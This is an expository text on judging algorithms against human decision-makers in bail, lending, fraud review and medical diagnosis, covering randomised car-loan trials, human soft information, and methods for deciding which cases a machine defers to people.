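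A court that wants to apply the bar to its own judges could combine these designs. It could withhold the tool's report in a random half of cases, as Dane County did, and record what the tool would have recommended. It could then set the cutoff so that the tool recommends detaining as many people as the judges detain when they decide alone. The court still would not know the outcomes for people the judges detained but the tool would have recommended releasing, so it could only estimate a range. The range would be narrower if some judges released nearly everyone the tool rated low-risk.

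## Running the comparison in credit decisions

Lenders can compare people with a machine more easily than courts can, because the outcome of every loan can be measured in money. If a lender approves a borrower who defaults (a false negative), it loses part of what it lent. If it refuses an applicant who would have repaid (a false positive), it loses only the profit on the loan, and much of the remaining harm falls on the applicant.

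The lender can also calculate its cost ratio from profit, without a survey. Suppose it earns $1,000 on each repaid loan and loses $5,000 on each default. Approving one borrower who defaults (a false negative) is then as bad for the lender as rejecting five who would have repaid (false positives), so its cost ratio is 0.2.

Lenders, like courts, do not find out how the people they refused would have behaved. But a refused application earns the lender nothing, whatever the applicant would have done. A lender can therefore send a random half of its applications to a machine and the rest to its staff, then compare the profits of the two halves without estimating missing outcomes. This comparison does not measure the harm to refused applicants.

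### A randomised trial in car loans

A large American car lender ran an experiment of this kind, which Jansen, Nguyen and Shams analysed in *Rise of the Machines* (2025). In 2013 the lender introduced an automated system that could replace its underwriters, the employees who decide whether to lend and on what terms. It randomly assigned each application to the system or an underwriter. About 2 million applications led to 140,000 loans. The number of loans is low partly because car dealers send each application to several lenders at once, and those that approve it bid for the loan, as Jansen and colleagues explain in an early draft, *Human vs. Machine* (2020).

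The underwriters' loans made a profit of 26.4% of the money invested, and the machine's made 2.7 percentage points more, a relative increase of 10.2%. The default rate was about 23.5% for the underwriters and 1.6 points lower for the machine, a relative reduction of 6.8%. Many loans were still running, so Jansen and colleagues had to estimate the remaining payments. Among the roughly 19,000 loans that had reached the end of their original term, the machine's profit advantage was almost the same, at 2.5 points.

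The machine used a simple equation from an ordinary regression, with inputs such as income and credit score. The underwriters followed guidelines that sorted borrowers into risk tiers, each with its own interest rate.

Part of the additional profit came at borrowers' expense, because the machine's loans carried interest rates 0.44 percentage points higher. On a five-year loan of $18,000 at around 19%, that adds about $260, or 1.5% of the loan. The extra interest could therefore account for up to about half of the 2.7-point advantage, though the real share is smaller because many borrowers default or repay early. The lower default rate is better evidence that the machine assessed risk well, because higher interest usually makes a loan harder to repay.

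The machine and the underwriters each made about half of the loans, so the machine did not earn more simply by refusing far more people. But the researchers had no data on refused applications, so they could not count false positives for either.

*Rise of the Machines* reports that people and the machine performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans, but people did much worse as risk and complexity rose. Jansen and colleagues measured a loan's complexity by the typical error in predicting default for similar loans. The machine's profit was 5.3 points higher for borrowers with low credit scores and high debts relative to income. It was still 2.6 points higher for those with high scores and low debts, so performance on the easier loans was only roughly similar.

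### Why the underwriters did worse

The underwriters' pay gave them a reason to make loans that were bad for the lender. Indarte (2021), discussing *Rise of the Machines*, notes that underwriters earned an average of about $41 per contract, plus a quarterly payment based on how their loans performed. An underwriter who offered a risky borrower a low rate was more likely to win the contract, and the lender bore most of the loss if the borrower defaulted.

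Jansen and colleagues found signs of this around one of the lender's rules. If a high-risk borrower wanted a loan of more than 125% of the car's value, the underwriter needed an exception and had to charge more, which made the bid less competitive. The underwriters' loans clustered just below 125%, and the borrowers there were unusually likely to have been bankrupt. On these loans, the machine's profit was 7.5 points higher than the underwriters', and its default rate after three years was about 8 points lower.

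The other proposed cause is that people struggle to combine many facts about a complicated borrower. Indarte asks whether this is a separate cause, because complex loans may also be easier to manipulate. She suggests checking whether the clustering below 125% is stronger among complex loans. If pay is the main problem, a lender applying the human-only bar could raise its human baseline by changing the pay, and the machine might then have a much smaller advantage.

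Indarte also considers whether the underwriters earned less because they were cautious. They might have preferred safe loans with modest returns, which would lower profits without being a mistake. That preference should also have led to fewer defaults than the machine had, but the underwriters had more. Comparing how much returns varied for the underwriters and the machine would be a more direct test.

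Indarte's remaining doubt is about the randomisation. To confirm that the machine and the underwriters received similar applications, one would want to compare all the applicants, including those who were turned down, and to know exactly how the lender assigned them. Indarte suggests checking details that should not affect a decision, such as the day of the week. In the published appendix, Jansen and colleagues adjust for the day of the week and of the month, along with borrower, car and loan characteristics. The machine's advantage is 2.4 points, the same as without the date adjustments. This suggests that dates do not explain the advantage, but it does not replace a comparison of all the applicants.

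### Underwriting in a crisis

The trial's data end in 2019, before the pandemic. In *When Models Fail*, Khoei (2025) compared automated and human underwriting of American car loans before and after COVID-19. No lender in this study assigned applications at random, but some automated far more of their decisions for borrowers above a credit score threshold, so Khoei could compare similar borrowers just above and just below it.

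Before the pandemic, automated loans and those approved by people performed about equally well. This is consistent with the trial, because the thresholds were at fairly high credit scores, where the machine's advantage was smaller. After the pandemic began, automated loans defaulted more often. Underwriters had become more careful, approving smaller loans with shorter terms, while the automated systems still relied on data from normal times. Khoei also found that fully automated lenders did worse than lenders that used both methods, especially with poorer borrowers.

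Lenders that still had underwriters sent them only modestly more applications during the crisis, because the existing staff had little spare time and hiring was slow. A lender that had dismissed its underwriters after a good result in 2019 would have found it even harder to return applications to human review. A human-only baseline from calm years is therefore weak evidence of whether people or the machine would do better in a crisis, and a lender that relies on one should plan for the machine to fail when conditions change suddenly.

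### What people can add

Loan officers, like judges, often have soft information, meaning facts and impressions that are hard to record as data, such as whether a borrower seems honest or why a shop had a bad year. Liu (2020), in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, separated small-business loan officers' decisions into a part based on recorded facts and a part based on soft information. A machine-learning model was much better than the officers at using the recorded facts. People are therefore most likely to improve decisions when they know something the data leave out.

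Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, ran an experiment with 428 companies that sell goods to other businesses on credit. All used a platform that scored their customers and recommended a credit limit for each. The researchers gave a random half of the companies a slider for moving the limit up or down and instructed them to use their expertise and private information. Companies with the slider increased their departures from the recommendations by 18% more than the others did.

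These companies' customers later paid more reliably and had better credit scores, but the improvement came only from private firms with no public accounts or social media pages. For other customers, the extra discretion made no clear difference. Public sources, including social media, had apparently given the model enough information to replace some of what a supplier might know about a small firm.

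Where several suppliers competed for the same customer, companies with the slider took on worse credit risks and received more orders. Their discretion led to worse results as measured by late payments, but it may still have been good for business. Costello and colleagues point out that people may pursue future sales as well as low risk, while a model usually has a single target. They also warn that the experiment was short and did not test people against a machine. Companies without the slider could still depart from the recommendations, so neither group was fully automated.

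*The Power of Disagreement*, a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University and colleagues, comes closer to testing the human-only bar. It compared loan evaluators alone, an algorithm alone, and evaluators who saw the algorithm's recommendation. The researchers varied how much information the evaluators had and whether they could see the algorithm's reasons. People and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone, by an amount that depended on these conditions. Even if the algorithm alone had beaten the evaluators and so passed the bar, using both would still have been better.

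The improvement came from a small number of well-chosen overrides. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu says that the algorithm was already very accurate and that evaluators who disagreed with it too often made decisions worse. Seeing the algorithm's reasons helped evaluators notice cases where those reasons seemed to contradict each other, and the algorithm was more likely to be wrong in those cases. Evaluators who saw the reasons did not disagree much more often. General differences between how people and the algorithm made decisions also led to disagreement, but that disagreement did not improve the results.

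Lu reports that this reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing bad loans. Lu uses "Type II error" for rejecting a qualified borrower, which is a false positive in the terms used here, and "Type I error" for lending to a borrower who defaults, which is a false negative. Many statistics textbooks instead use "Type I" for false positives, so comparing lending studies requires checking which outcome counts as positive in each.

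### A lender that brought its loan officers back

Indarte had asked whether machines would do worse with small businesses, where soft information matters more. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a lender in Zhejiang, China, that has made such loans in three different ways:

- From 2016 to 2020, loan officers decided, using financial records and soft information such as a borrower's reputation.
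- From 2021 to mid-2023, an AI system decided every application and nobody reviewed its decisions.
- Since mid-2023, the AI system has recommended a decision and a loan officer has made it.

The company brought people back because its circumstances had changed, not because the AI had failed a comparison with its former loan officers. Regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, competition had increased, and it wanted a wider range of clients, for whom soft information was likely to matter more.

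The cap mattered because the AI had dealt with risky borrowers partly by charging them more. Suppose a lender borrows at 3% a year and recovers half of any loan that defaults. If 20% of a group of borrowers will default, the lender breaks even on one-year loans at an interest rate of about 16%. If 30% will default, it needs about 26%. Under a 24% cap, it has to refuse the second group unless someone can tell which borrowers in that group are safer than they look.

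The new loan officers were experienced people from other institutions, not the staff of the first period. The AI examines more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, for how long and at what rate. The company then assigns the application at random to an officer, who talks to the applicant online for about half an hour. The judges in Angelova and colleagues' study had far less opportunity to learn anything new, because their hearings lasted less than five minutes.

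Chen and colleagues examined 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of them. On average, the officers approved a credit limit of about 162,000 yuan at 14.5% interest, while the AI had suggested 127,000 yuan at 18.2%. The officers' loans earned an average of 13,153 yuan each. Chen and colleagues estimate that the AI's recommendations would have earned 12,109 yuan, about 8% less.

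That estimate depends on assumptions about loans the company never made. Chen and colleagues assume borrowers would have defaulted equally often on the AI's terms, and a customer with half the credit limit would have borrowed half as much. For borrowers the AI would have refused, they assume the company would have lent the money to somebody else at its recent average rate.

The result also depends on how profit is measured. In an example from the paper, a customer borrowed 100,000 yuan on the officer's terms, and the company earned 5,933 yuan. On the AI's terms, the customer would have borrowed 50,000 yuan at a higher rate, and the company would have earned 3,491 yuan. The officer's loan earned more in total, but the AI's would have earned more per yuan lent (7.0% against 5.9%). On average, too, profit was a larger share of the credit limit for the AI (about 9.5%) than for the officers (8.1%).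 The officers therefore do better if the company has plenty of money to lend, but may do worse if it does not. Jansen and colleagues measured profit per dollar invested, so the two studies' results are not directly comparable.

### When officers raised or lowered profit

The officers' decisions reduced profit on about 43% of the loans. Chen and colleagues used the officers' written comments and the company's records to look for patterns. The table shows how much more or less the officers added to profit, per 100,000 yuan lent, when each condition was present.

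| Condition | Difference in yuan |
|---|---|
| Officer noted that the borrower's family would help | +460 |
| Officer explained a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | +440 |
| Officer wrote a long comment | +370 |
| Officer discussed the prospects of the business | +220 |
| A client or acquaintance had recommended the borrower | +220 |
| Borrower had loans from other lenders | −1,470 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same province | −1,000 |
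| Officer was behind colleagues in approving loans | −700 |
| Colleague handling the application worked in a remote area | −600 |
| Officer asked for documents the AI had already processed | −480 |
| Officer decided just before or after a holiday | −380 |
| Officer decided at a busy time of day | −230 |

The first five conditions indicate soft information, and all are associated with higher profit, but the largest losses are bigger than any of these gains. Chen and colleagues attribute the losses to favouritism towards people from home, pressure to approve more loans, weak supervision of distant staff, tiredness, and reluctance to trust the AI.

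An officer who asks again for a business licence may distrust the AI, but may also have noticed something odd. Officers may do badly with borrowers who have several loans because such cases are complicated, as Jansen and colleagues found with car loans, rather than because they distrust the AI. These findings are all correlations, so they do not show that telling officers to write longer comments would make the company money.

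Before July 2024, the company had no formal policy for judging its officers, who had reason to focus on approving many loans. The new policy gave equal weight to the number of loans and their default rate. After the change, comments about family support and business prospects were associated with larger gains, and the losses from shared origins and remote areas were no longer statistically significant. But the losses associated with distrust of the AI grew, and tiredness began to matter. The company also separated its lending and sales departments around that time, so the new policy may not be the only cause. Even so, the results suggest that a human baseline depends on how the lender pays and manages its staff.

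Profit also leaves out some of the harm to borrowers. Chen and colleagues studied profit instead of losses from default because the company eventually recovers the principal of nearly all its loans. To do so, it may contact a borrower's relatives and business associates to shame the borrower into paying. The accounts record the money recovered but not the effect on the borrower. They also cannot show how many good applicants the company refuses, because data-protection law prevents it from keeping information about rejected applications.

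### Passing on profit and failing on refusals

A hypothetical example shows how much this omission can matter. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans, of whom 800 would repay and 200 would default. As before, the lender earns $1,000 on each repaid loan and loses $5,000 on each default.

| | Repaid loans | Defaults (false negatives) | Good applicants refused (false positives) | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
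| Loan officers | 620 | 80 | 180 | $220,000 |
| Machine, strict cutoff | 530 | 30 | 270 | $380,000 |
| Machine, looser cutoff | 640 | 75 | 160 | $265,000 |

At the strict cutoff, the machine passes a human-only bar based on profit because it earns $160,000 more than the officers. It also refuses 90 more people who would have repaid. If going without the loan costs each of them more than about $1,780, their combined losses exceed the lender's gain, and the machine fails a bar that counts both. Adding $1,780 to the cost of each false positive raises the cost ratio from the lender's 0.2 to the break-even level of about 0.56.

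The threshold depends on what else the comparison counts. Default can harm borrowers as well as lenders, and the machine prevents 50 defaults. If each default would have cost the borrower $2,000, wrongly refused applicants would have to lose about $2,890 each before the machine failed the comparison. They would lose much less if they could easily borrow elsewhere, as some car buyers can when several lenders bid for the same loan.

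The officers' 1,000 applications produce 620 repaid loans, and the machine's 1,000 produce 530. The lender cannot tell which refused applicants would have repaid, but if it assigns applications at random, it can measure this difference of 90 by the same reasoning as in the Dane County trial.

The fault is in the cutoff, since the machine predicts default better than the officers do. At the looser cutoff, it makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than they do and still earns $45,000 more. But it earns $115,000 less there than at the strict cutoff, so a lender that considers only profit will choose the strict one and refuse 110 more people who would have repaid.

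## Deciding which cases go to a person

The human-only bar compares two policies. Either a person decides every case or a machine does. An organisation can also divide the cases between them, and the comparison of totals does not show how well that would work. Suppose an organisation has 1,000 cases of three kinds, with these error rates:

| | Cases | Machine's error rate | People's error rate | Machine's errors | People's errors |
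|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 600 | 2% | 6% | 12 | 36 |
| Middling | 300 | 20% | 15% | 60 | 45 |
| Unusual | 100 | 50% | 20% | 50 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 12.2% | 10.1% | 122 | 101 |

The machine makes 122 errors and people make 101, so the machine does not meet the bar. But if the machine decided only the easy cases and deferred the other 400 to people, there would be 77 errors (12 + 45 + 20). That is 24 fewer than people make alone, and people would have 600 fewer cases to decide.

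If the developers then halve the machine's error rate on unusual cases, to 25%, it makes 97 errors in total and passes the bar. Full automation is still worse than deferral, which makes 77 errors as before, because people remain better at the middling and unusual cases. The bar therefore rules out the original machine, which would have helped, but allows full automation with the improved one, which makes 20 more errors than deferral.

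To find the better policy, the organisation needs a human baseline for each kind of case, and it must be able to tell which kind a case is before anyone decides it. Similar average accuracy does not show whether deferral will help. *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions* (2018) points out that people and formulas were about equally accurate in all three recidivism studies with accuracy figures in Grove and colleagues' review. Dividing the cases between people and formulas could improve accuracy a lot if they were wrong about different offenders, but not if they were wrong about the same ones.

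### When a review is worth its cost

An organisation should send a case to a person when the machine's expected loss on it is higher than the person's expected loss plus the cost of the review. In the original example, if every error counts as a loss of 1, sending an unusual case to a person saves 0.30, sending a middling case saves 0.05, and sending an easy case loses 0.04.

Suppose a review costs a tenth as much as an error. Then only the unusual cases are worth deferring, and the total cost is 102 (92 errors plus 10 for the reviews). Deferring all 400 harder cases costs 117, full automation costs 122, and sending every case to a person costs 201. With the improved machine, reviewing an unusual case also saves only 0.05 errors, so full automation is the cheapest policy, at 97. Deferral would then be cheaper only if a review cost less than 0.05 errors.

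Human review takes staff time and can delay the decision. A defendant may wait in jail during the review, and a person applying for a car loan may lose the car to another buyer.

When the two kinds of mistake differ in cost by a ratio r, releasing a defendant with a probability p of reoffending has an expected cost of p, and detaining them has an expected cost of r × (1 − p). The machine selects the option with the lower expected cost. At r = 0.5, that cost is highest, at 0.33, for a defendant at the cutoff of 33%, and falls to 0.10 for defendants with a risk of 10% or 80%. Reviews are therefore most valuable near the cutoff, provided that people are equally good at all cases.

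### From the reject option to triage

The oldest method does not take into account how good people are at each case. In 1970 C. K. Chow analysed recognition programs with a "reject option", which decline to answer whenever their chance of being wrong exceeds a fixed limit. The limit represents how undesirable it is to decline. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) traces the simplest deferral systems back to this work.

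With a limit of 10%, the reject option would correctly defer the middling and unusual cases in the example. But if people got 60% of the unusual cases wrong, the program would still defer them because its confidence in them is low, and the total would be 117 errors. If it kept them, the total would be 107.

Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, added an estimate of people's errors. For each case, their method subtracts the machine's expected error from the person's, then assigns the cases with the largest differences to the machine. People divide a fixed amount of effort among the rest, so each remaining case can get more attention.

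Raghu and colleagues tested ways of dividing cases between doctors and a diagnostic program, using photographs of the back of the eye. Doctors use these photographs to decide whether a person with diabetes needs to see a specialist. The correct answer was the one that several doctors had agreed on after discussion. Raghu and colleagues trained two additional neural networks, one to predict where doctors would disagree with each other and one to predict where the program would disagree with doctors. Doctors alone had an error rate of about 5.5%, and the program alone had one of about 4%. The best division of the images lowered the error rate to about 3.5%, so full automation was not the best policy even though the program passed a human-only bar.

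Doctors were less likely than the program to make an error on only about 5% of the images. Some of the improvement came from using the doctors' freed time to have several of them look at each remaining image. The 3.5% result may be slightly optimistic because it is the best of many possible ways to divide the images between doctors and the program, although a second set of images showed the same pattern.

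Raghu and colleagues could also pick out a group of images on which the program made no errors. The group contained 35% of the images when they used only the program's own uncertainty, and 44% when they used the two additional networks. Even a hospital that considered a machine's mistake far worse than a doctor's could reasonably automate those images. A bail court is unlikely to find such a group, because it has to predict a future crime rather than detect a disease already visible in a photograph, and some people with very low risk scores do reoffend.

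### Learning to defer

Raghu and colleagues built the diagnostic program first and worked out the division of cases afterwards. In "learning to defer", which David Madras and colleagues proposed in 2018, developers train two models together. A classifier predicts the outcome, and a rejector decides whether the classifier or the person handles the case. The training data must contain the facts of each case, the true outcome and a prediction that a person made. The aim is to minimise the error of the whole system:

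system error = P(machine keeps the case and is wrong) + P(machine defers the case and the person is wrong).

In the example, the best division has a system error of 0.077. Standard training methods cannot minimise system error directly, because they improve a model in tiny steps, and a tiny step usually leaves the number of errors unchanged. Researchers therefore use a surrogate loss, a smoother quantity that should fall when the system error falls. Madras and colleagues added the machine's loss to the person's loss, weighting each by the probability that the machine or the person, respectively, would handle the case. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues say in *Who Should Predict?* (2023) that this loss is hard to minimise and has performed poorly in practice.

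In 2020 Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag proposed treating deferral as one more answer a model can give. For bail, the answers would be "will reoffend", "will not reoffend" and "ask a person". Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, explain that each answer has a penalty in each training case. For a defendant who reoffended, the penalty is 0 for "will reoffend" and 1 for "will not reoffend". The penalty for "ask a person" is 0 if the person in the training data predicted the crime and 1 if they did not. The model therefore learns to defer on cases like those that people got right. Developers can add the cost of a review to the penalty for "ask a person".

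With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, minimising Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate loss also minimises the system error. This guarantee does not cover simple models. Mozannar and colleagues demonstrated the problem using artificial data on which a simple classifier, a simple rejector and a person could together make no mistakes. Five earlier methods reached only 87 to 92% accuracy. Their new surrogate reached 98%, though Madras and colleagues' method, despite its supposed problems, reached 99%.

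The new surrogate converts the model's scores for the three answers into shares that add up to 1. Suppose the shares for a defendant who reoffended are 0.3 for "will reoffend", 0.2 for "will not reoffend" and 0.5 for "ask a person". If the person was wrong, only the first share counts, and the loss is −2 ln(0.3), or about 2.4. If the person was right, the first and third shares both count, and the loss is −2 ln(0.8), or about 0.4. The model can therefore defer the cases that people get right and concentrate on the others. Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate penalises the model for failing to learn the answer even to cases it defers.

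### Why the best division is hard to find

Mozannar and colleagues also proved that learning to defer can be computationally hard when the classifier and the rejector are both linear rules, which add up weighted facts about a case and compare the total with a cutoff. Even if some pair of linear rules would make no mistakes when combined with the person's decisions, no efficient algorithm can always find a pair that does noticeably better than a coin toss, unless NP = RP. If NP = RP, fast randomised algorithms exist for a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe have none. Without deferral, finding a perfect linear rule is easy whenever one exists.

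In the proof, the person always answers "no", so the system answers "yes" only if the rejector keeps the case and the classifier answers "yes". The case must therefore satisfy two linear conditions at once. Earlier research had shown that learning two such conditions from examples is hard.

This result concerns the worst case, so a court may still find a good rule for its own data. Mozannar and colleagues give an exact method, a mixed-integer linear program, that finds the pair with the fewest errors on a training set of moderate size. In a test with 1,000 artificial cases, the lowest possible error rate was 7.5%. On new cases, the exact method had an error rate of 11.2%, compared with 17.8% for the new surrogate and 21.4% for the best earlier method.

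An organisation can avoid some of the difficulty by training in stages, as Raghu and colleagues did, but the classifier is then trained partly to do well on cases that people will handle anyway. Charusaie and colleagues proved that this can make the system much less accurate when the models are simple. With a linear rule based on nine facts, the number used by the Public Safety Assessment, staged training could lower accuracy by at least nine percentage points in the worst case (1/11, from a formula that depends on the model's flexibility). Staged training also lets the classifier learn from old cases for which nobody recorded a person's prediction.

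Alves and colleagues argue against training the two models together because the classifier learns least about the cases it expects to defer, and so will do badly on them if no reviewer is available. Human review can fall short in this way. During the pandemic, the car lenders in Khoei's study could not quickly send more applications to people.

### A test with real predictions of reoffending

Mozannar and colleagues tested seven methods on the COMPAS data from Florida, using the predictions that Dressel and Farid had collected from online participants. The final accuracy of people and machine together was:

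| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Deferral by the machine's confidence alone | 67.8% |
| Comparison of the machine's and the person's expected errors (Raghu and colleagues) | 67.7% |
| Weighted losses (Madras and colleagues) | 66.3% |
| "Ask a person" as an additional answer (Mozannar and Sontag) | 66.8% |
| New surrogate (Mozannar and colleagues) | 67.0% |
| Two other methods | 66.2% and 68.2% |

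Modelling the person brought no clear benefit over looking only at the machine's confidence, as Chow proposed. Each test set contained about 200 defendants, and Mozannar and colleagues averaged the results over five random divisions of the data. A gap of two percentage points is about four defendants per test set, so the ranking of the methods means little. The results are also close to the 68% that Lin and colleagues' statistical model reached without help from people.

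This is unsurprising, because the participants knew only what was in the data about the defendants. Deferral can help more when reviewers have private information, as the better judges in Angelova and colleagues' study seemed to. The test therefore shows that deferring to lay people who have the same few facts as the machine is of little use, but it doesn't show what would happen if the machine deferred to judges who could question defendants.

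### Several reviewers with limited time

A court or bank usually has several reviewers, who differ in skill and can each take a limited number of cases. Giving each case to the best available reviewer can lead to fewer correct decisions overall. Suppose two officers must take one application each. Officer A has a 90% chance of deciding the first correctly and an 80% chance for the second, while Officer B has chances of 85% and 50%. Giving the first application to A, who is better at it, leaves the second to B, for an expected 1.40 correct decisions. Swapping the applications raises that to 1.65.

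Alves and colleagues' method considers all the cases in a batch together. It has three parts:

1. A classifier estimates the probability that each application is fraudulent.
2. A second model estimates how likely each reviewer is to decide each case correctly. It needs only one reviewer's past decision per case, whereas earlier methods assumed that every reviewer had decided every case.
3. A solver assigns the cases so that the expected cost of mistakes is as low as possible and nobody exceeds their quota.

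Managers can change the quotas from day to day without retraining the models. In training, developers give more weight to cases where a mistake would be more serious.

The researchers tested the method on artificial bank account applications that resemble real ones, 1.1% of which are fraudulent. A program first flagged suspicious applications, and nine analysts and a classifier then shared these alerts about equally. The cost ratio was 0.057 in the main scenarios, so one missed fraud counted as much as about 18 wrongly rejected customers. The other scenarios used ratios five times higher and five times lower.

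On average, the method reduced the cost of mistakes by 8.4%. In one of the main scenarios, where each missed fraud had a cost of 1, mistakes cost 4.01 per 100 alerts when the classifier decided everything, 3.5 when alerts were assigned at random, 3.55 under an older method that gives each case to the best person with time left, and 3.19 under the new method. The new method was significantly better than the older one in five of the six scenarios. In the sixth, it was no better than random assignment, and its estimates of which analysts would be right were worse than chance.

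All nine analysts were simulated. A formula set each analyst's probability of error based on the details of the application, and the researchers assumed that every analyst would do better than someone who rejected every alert. The experiment therefore shows that the method can exploit patterns in reviewers' mistakes if they exist, but not that real fraud analysts' mistakes have such patterns. It also provides no human-only baseline, because it never measures how the analysts perform when they decide every case without the classifier.

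Fixed quotas don't account for the delays that build up when cases queue. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) models content moderation, where an algorithm classifies each post, decides whether to send it for review and schedules the review. The algorithm also learns from the reviews, but it learns later when reviewers are busy, and it learns nothing from posts that nobody reviews. Sending one more post to a reviewer delays all those behind it. In a bail court with the same problem, each review would cause more total delay when more people were already waiting.

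### Setting two cutoffs

The simplest deferral policy for an organisation with a risk score uses two cutoffs. The machine decides cases below the lower one and above the upper one, and people decide those in between. In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, Muric and Minton (2026) choose the cutoffs by trying many pairs, discarding those that would create more reviews than staff can handle, and keeping the best remaining pair. Repeating this for different staff sizes shows how much an additional reviewer would improve the results. The improvement shrinks as staff numbers grow, because reviewers get the most uncertain cases first.

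Muric and Minton's main formula defines "best" by counting only true positives. Taken literally, it would let a court achieve a perfect result by detaining everybody without review. In a footnote, they suggest weighting all four outcomes (true and false positives and negatives) by how harmful each one is, and a court would need that version.

They also assume that reviewers are never wrong, which can make far more cases seem worth reviewing. Suppose r is 0.5 and a review costs 0.10. With perfect reviewers, a review is worthwhile for defendants whose risk is between 10% and 80%. If reviewers' mistakes add an average cost of 0.15 per case, the range shrinks to between 25% and 50%. If that average is 0.25, no case is worth reviewing, because a review then costs 0.35 in total and the machine's expected cost is at most 0.33, which it reaches at the cutoff.

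Muric and Minton tested their method on simulated scores that mostly lay near 0 or 1, as scores do in their own record-matching work. Few cases fall in the middle, so a small staff can review them. Risk scores for defendants are rarely so extreme. In Kleinberg and colleagues' New York data, even the riskiest 1% of defendants had an average predicted risk of 62.6%. With cutoffs of 10% and 80%, the machine would release some people by itself, but a person would make almost every decision to detain.

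### Admission to a diversion programme

Adult Redeploy Illinois offers treatment and supervision in the community to people who would otherwise go to prison. Places are limited, and a judge and other court staff often decide together who gets one. *Admission Decisions under Imperfect Classification* (2025), by Zhiqiang Zhang, Pengyi Shi and Amy Ward, uses the programme's data to simulate how a machine and human reviewers could share these decisions.

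According to Chicago Booth's *The Best Experts May Be People-Assisted Machines*, the machine gives each candidate a priority score that weighs the savings from avoiding prison against the cost of the programme and of any new crime. Nobody knows a candidate's true risk, so the machine averages over the possibilities. For example, if admitting a low-risk person would save $20,000 and admitting a high-risk person would lose $10,000, a candidate with a 60% chance of being low-risk would score $8,000. Zhang, Shi and Ward prove that admitting people by priority score is the best policy when the true risks are known. It is still the best policy when they are unknown, as long as the prediction errors meet a certain condition.

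Human review improved the average quality of decisions in the simulations, and it helped most when the machine's admission decision was uncertain. But costs did not fall steadily as review increased. One reason is that places are limited, so a correction in one case affects another. Suppose the machine's estimates of the value of admitting three candidates, A, B and C, are $12,000, $10,000 and $8,000, but the true values are $2,000, −$5,000 and $9,000. There is one place, and the machine assigns it to A. A reviewer correctly sees that A is a poor choice and refuses. The place then goes to B, next in the machine's ranking, and the programme is $7,000 worse off than if nobody had reviewed the case. The reviewer would have needed to look at B and C as well.

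These simulations also assume perfect reviewers, so they do not test whether real court staff would improve the machine's decisions. The machine itself may be weak, as the narrator of a Chicago Booth video points out, because the data cover only people whom the programme admitted (the selective labels problem again).

Better predictions could also change which cases need a person. In related work on a diversion programme, Bingxuan Li, Shi and Ward trained a language model to reason like an experienced case manager. They used 40 patterns of reasoning, based on experts' advice, to generate 3,000 artificial training cases. Their tool, FLAME, was about 75% accurate in predicting reoffending, compared with 45 to 60% for traditional machine-learning models. FLAME's remaining errors alone don't justify Chicago Booth's conclusion that people still have a role, since the case managers might make more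 mistakes than FLAME does.

### Measuring the effect of deferral

A deferral system's overall accuracy does not show whether sending cases to people helped. In *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024) ask what would have happened to the deferred cases if the machine had decided them.

An organisation can easily measure the benefit of deferral if it can also run the machine on the deferred cases. In the original example, the machine would make 110 errors on the 400 deferred cases and people would make 65, so deferral raises accuracy on these cases by 11.25 percentage points. It raises the accuracy of the whole system by only 4.5 points, because people see 40% of the cases. Researchers usually report the second figure, which understates how much better people are at the cases they receive.

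On a set of posts that may contain hate speech, Palomba and colleagues found that people were 29.5 percentage points more accurate than the machine on the 10% of posts that it deferred to them, which adds about 3 points to the accuracy of the whole system. On photographs of galaxies, deferring 10 or 20% of the images seemed to raise accuracy slightly, but the effect was not statistically significant. Deferring more than about 30% made the results worse. None of the study's five datasets was about reoffending or credit, and one used simulated human answers.

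Sometimes the machine's predictions for deferred cases are unavailable, for example because its owner will not give them to an outside auditor. Palomba and colleagues then compare cases just on either side of the deferral cutoff, a method known as regression discontinuity. Suppose a system defers every case with an uncertainty score of 40 or more. Cases that score 39 and 41 should be almost equally difficult, so if accuracy jumps from 70% to 76% at the cutoff, people are about six percentage points more accurate than the machine there. This result applies only near the cutoff, not to the most unusual cases. The method also requires that difficulty does not jump at the cutoff, as it might if staff adjusted the scores of cases they wanted to see. In tests with real data, most of these estimates were not statistically significant, partly because few cases were close enough to the cutoff.

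Both methods compare decisions with the correct answers, but a bail court doesn't have those answers for the people it detains. Near the cutoff, the court could avoid this problem by reasoning as Ben-Michael and colleagues did in Dane County. Suppose that, of every 1,000 defendants just below the cutoff, the machine releases 700 who stay out of trouble and 150 who reoffend. Of every 1,000 just above it, people release 720 who stay out of trouble and 140 who reoffend. If the two groups are alike, deferral prevents 20 false positives and 10 false negatives per 1,000 defendants, even though nobody knows which of the detained were harmless. A lender could likewise compare its profit per application on the two sides of its cutoff.

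Neither comparison shows how people would do on the easy cases, which they no longer see. An organisation could also send people a small random sample of those cases to keep its human-only baseline up to date.

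## Checking that people perform as the baseline assumed

Once a machine decides some of the cases or gives advice on them, the people whose unaided work set the baseline have a different job, and they may perform better or worse than they did before. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, deferring the 400 harder ones to people led to 77 errors, compared with 101 when people decided everything. The total of 77 is correct only if people still make 65 errors on those 400 cases. If their error rate on those cases rose by six percentage points, from about 16% to 22%, they would make 24 more errors and the gain would disappear.

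### A different mix of cases

Deferral rules send people the cases that are hard for a machine, and a class is often hard because the training data contains few examples of it. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays, including those of Raghu and colleagues and Mozannar and colleagues. About 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When the machine deferred roughly 10% of all images, it deferred 38 to 48% of those with a collapsed lung. On a set of tweets, making one class rare in the training data raised its share of the deferred tweets from about half to about 90%.

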